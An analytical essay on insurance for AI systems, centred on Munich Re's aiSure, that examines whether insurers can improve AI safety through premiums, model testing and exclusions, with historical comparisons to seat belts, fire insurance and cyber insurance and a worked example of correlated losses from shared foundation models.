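Von Gablenz told the news agency AFP, in Urbain's *Who covers AI business blunders?*, that the risk of a model making errors or hallucinating "cannot be fully avoided in any ...". He argued that AI systems are statistical models, and every statistical model has some uncertainty.

For many tasks he is right. A fraud detector has data on the payment but not on the buyer's intentions, so if an honest and a dishonest purchase look identical, it must misclassify one of them. But engineers can often reduce the error rate greatly, and for some tasks almost to zero. If a program can check every answer, as with a formal mathematical proof, users can throw away the wrong ones.

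A business doesn't have to insure the errors that remain. It can have people check the output, keep AI away from the riskiest decisions or bear the losses itself. Small, predictable losses are usually cheaper to bear, because an insurer would charge for them and add its own expenses. Insurance is worth more when a loss could be large or its size is unknown. In his interview with Munich Re, von Gablenz said that 74% of the companies it surveyed already used AI, but about 60% of chief executives hesitated to invest further because of concerns about liability and returns. He called this hesitation "healthy" but thought it shouldn't stop innovation.

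Insurers won't cover some errors. Armilla, for example, avoids medical diagnosis and mental health applications, according to Urbain. Von Gablenz mentions the danger that a model's mistake could injure a patient. A payout would compensate the patient but wouldn't make the model safer. Insurance can improve safety only if the insurer's conditions or prices change what developers do.

### Did insurers bring in the seat belt?

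Von Gablenz told NBC News in *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer* that the demands of insurance drove the broad adoption of the safety belt in cars, and that insurance "can play the same role for AI".

Insurers played a smaller part in the history of seat belts. In 1956 only 2% of Ford buyers paid $27 for optional belts, according to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. The broker, itself part of the insurance industry, credits the change to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and the consumer movement it started, which led to a federal safety act in 1966. The US government required belts in all new cars from 1968, despite opposition from carmakers, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

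A seat belt protects only people who wear it, and in a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans opposed laws making belts compulsory. That year, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them, and other states followed.

Insurers fought hardest over passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts, which protect people who do not buckle up. The federal rules changed often, according to a timeline from the LSU Law Center. An early version let carmakers instead fit a device that stopped the car from starting until the belts were fastened. They chose that option, and in 1974 Congress banned rules requiring it. The Ford administration withdrew the passive restraint rules, and the Carter administration issued new ones for 1982. The Reagan administration withdrew those in 1981 because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could disconnect.

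The insurer State Farm challenged the last withdrawal and won. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court found that the government had failed to consider requiring airbags and had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly. The ruling forced the government to reconsider, but did not order carmakers to install anything. A new standard followed in 1984, after what the US Department of Justice called "nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking, and litigation". The new standard also encouraged states to pass seat belt laws, because the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population did so.

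Insurers also helped outside the courts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that they developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers made cars safer largely by producing evidence and pressing for stricter law, so the seat belt is a poor example of insurers' demands changing an industry by themselves.

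Fire insurance is a better example. The Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin co-founded in the 1700s, insured only buildings that met its safety standards, according to NBC News. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. In both cases, insurers set or supported technical standards that applied to many customers. The Insure AI team examines models one at a time, so its effect on the wider industry will depend on whether other developers adopt the practices it rewards.

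AI also changes faster than cars did. A seat belt works much the same way in every car and does not stop the car from being useful. AI developers have no single device they can add to every model, and a precaution that works on one model may fail on the next, as the Insure AI team's own tests of safer prompts showed.

### Premiums as "soft regulation"

Munich Re's summary of von Gablenz's interview with China Banking and Insurance News describes insurance as "soft regulation," though that may not be his exact wording. The idea is that a low premium rewards the developer of a reliable model and shows customers that the model is good.

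Other supporters of AI insurance make the same argument. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a "virtuous circle" in which companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, the practices become industry standards, and the standards make safety cheaper for everyone. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* adds that competition encourages insurers to find precautions that are worth their cost, because insurers attract customers by offering more cover for less money.

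The reward may be small, however. In the invented example of the fraud detector, a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the miss rate costs the shop an extra €20,000 a year before compensation. The insurer's expected payout rises by only €11,000, because the shop still bears misses up to the guaranteed level. If the premium is based on the insurer's costs, the supplier has a reason to spend up to about €11,000 a year to prevent the rise. Spending €15,000 would still benefit the supplier and shop combined, but the saving on the premium alone would not cover it.

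The premium is also hard for customers to interpret. They may never see it, and a supplier can lower it by promising less. A detector guaranteed to catch 90% of frauds may be cheaper to insure than a better one guaranteed to catch 99%. Customers learn more from the guarantee, if they know the threshold, the compensation and the exclusions.

Insurance can make people less careful because the insurer pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by leaving part of the loss with the customer, charging riskier customers more, monitoring what customers do and refusing claims from those who break the policy's terms. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall.

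The evidence that insurance reduces harm is mixed. In a US study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced the harm.

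Trout concludes that insurance can do less to reduce harm from small risks and from products that injure their own users, because customers already punish companies for bad products. Most of what aiSure covers falls into these categories. A shop that keeps losing money to fraud will change its detector whether or not the detector is insured. But Trout also says insurance can help correct customers' lack of information, and Munich Re's examination gives a shop evidence about a start-up's software before the shop buys it. aiSure may therefore improve safety more by testing models than by pricing their risk.

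Performance guarantees also reduce a problem with liability insurance. An insurer can reduce legal claims by making its customers safer, or by helping them hide evidence and defend lawsuits. Trout calls hiding evidence and defending lawsuits the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and cites examples from cyber and employment insurance. Guarantees based on a measured error rate make these tactics less useful, because the insurer owes the money even if nobody sues. aiSure's cover for discrimination and copyright claims lacks this advantage.

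Buying the insurance is voluntary, which limits its influence on the developers who most need it. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a seller of AI insurance, argues that overconfident founders tend to buy too little. He favours a carefully designed mandate for the developers of the most advanced models. The economist Gillian Hadfield described a less demanding scheme to NBC News, in which governments would set acceptable levels of risk, independent organisations would check whether AI systems met them, and insurers could require compliance as a condition of cover.

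### Tests in place of past losses

Insurers usually base prices on past claims, but a new AI model has none. Von Gablenz's team relies more on model tests than on historical losses, according to NBC News.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. By the time an insurer has collected several years of claims, few people would still be using the systems involved. Test scores can serve as "quasi-actuarial data" about the current system.

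Tests work well for common errors. An insurer can run a fraud detector on 100,000 past payments in an afternoon and get a precise error rate. But drift can make that rate outdated, as it did for the fraud model that Munich Re insured during the pandemic. Retesting the model during the policy would detect such a change sooner but would not prevent the first losses.

Rare, severe errors are harder to price. Suppose a chatbot answers five million questions a year and gives dangerous advice once in a million replies, or about five times a year. If the insurer tests it on 10,000 questions, there is a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous replies. But that result would also be consistent with a rate as high as three in 10,000, or 1,500 dangerous replies a year, so the insurer could not set a sensible price from this test alone. It could look for failures with hostile prompts, but then it would have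 to estimate how often real users ask such questions.

A test also measures how often a model is wrong, but not how much each mistake will cost. A false statement in a chatbot's reply might cost nothing, or lead to a lawsuit over a death. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. For catastrophes such as the use of AI in biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems, they suggest special institutions, including government backstops and an insurer owned by the model developers.

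Past losses would help show whether test-based prices are right, but little data on them is public. Leung and colleagues mention a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents that found none caused by model drift, the risk most closely associated with aiSure. But Munich Re has disclosed claims caused by drift, and a fraud detector that gradually gets worse is unlikely to make the news. Munich Re could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing aiSure's predicted and actual losses, but it does not.

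### Will AI insurance follow cyber insurance?

Von Gablenz and Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, both compared AI insurance with cyber insurance, which began as a niche and grew into a multibillion-dollar market. Von Gablenz told AFP that AI insurance could surpass cyber insurance, but neither news report gives a date or calculation for his estimate. The consultancy Deloitte projects that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year by 2032, which Ramakrishnan considers too low.

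Demand seems strong. More than 90% of businesses in a Geneva Association survey wanted insurance against generative AI risks, although those that want cover may not buy it. The available cover is still specialised. Leung and colleagues found that Munich Re publicly claims aiSure covers 12 of the 55 AI threats they examined, compared with 44 for AIUC's policy.

Other insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, citing the Financial Times. Leung and colleagues list further filings by Cincinnati Financial and others. One of Berkley's exclusions applies to 39 of their 55 threats. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data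 company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

These exclusions may support von Gablenz's comparison. Many older policies neither explicitly included nor excluded cyberattacks, which insurers call "silent" cover. After the 2017 NotPetya attack caused large losses, the Lloyd's insurance market told its insurers to state clearly whether property policies covered cyber risks. Leung and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, with some insurers adding exclusions while others sell dedicated policies. A company that loses AI cover under its general policy has more reason to buy aiSure.

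But insurers also have reasons to stay out of the market that may persist as it grows. Tom's Hardware attributes the exclusion requests partly to fear of correlated losses. If AI insurers cannot control such losses, they may have to keep coverage limits low or leave the market after a bad year.

Cyber insurance is also a doubtful model for safety. When one company improves its security, attackers may turn to another, and Trout finds that insurers have struggled to coordinate their customers' defences. Attackers also change their methods, so it is hard to know which precautions will be worth paying for. AI insurance could repeat cyber insurance's commercial success without doing much to reduce harm.

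### Many clients, few models

Von Gablenz recognises the danger of correlated losses. In the Munich Re interview, he said the potential for systemic risk grows as companies delegate more essential processes to AI, and that correlations between algorithms or training data can amplify failures. His colleagues' experiments found such correlations in small models. The problem is much larger in the market for large general models, often called foundation models, where, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments.

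Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a limit of €500,000 and a 2% chance of a full loss in any year. It expects 20 claims a year, costing €10 million. If the clients' losses are independent, more than 35 claims will occur in fewer than one year in a thousand, so €17.5 million would almost always be enough. If instead all the clients depend on one foundation model and have their losses together, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and €500 million in the other. The average is still €10 million a year, but the insurer needs nearly 30 times as much money available to pay the claims in the bad year.

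Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon makes a similar point, which Leung and colleagues quote from the Financial Times. He says insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss from one client but cannot readily price a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a model provider's mistake. Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurability problem among the threats they studied, and found no public product that covers it across many insurers' clients.

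In an analysis of the market as of May 2026, they also examined how aiSure might limit the damage. Premiums rise with the volume of use, each guarantee has its own limit, and clients regularly submit performance reports that could reveal a cluster of failures early. The researchers had not seen any policy wording and call their observations hypotheses. The features they describe would help most with gradual failures. A limit on each guarantee caps how much one client can claim, but not how many clients can claim at once, and regular reports may come too late if an update breaks many products overnight.

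Spreading clients across several model providers would help more, if the models fail for different reasons. Leung and colleagues expect this to happen before larger solutions such as shared reinsurance pools or government support. Investors could also take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster occurs. But nobody has agreed on a measurable event to trigger payment, and a provider's outage may have little to do with its customers' losses.

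Until then, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks they cannot yet insure, such as losses from the failure of a model provider. These exclusions, like Munich Re's right to pause aiSure cover, help keep insurers solvent but could leave many clients uninsured at once.
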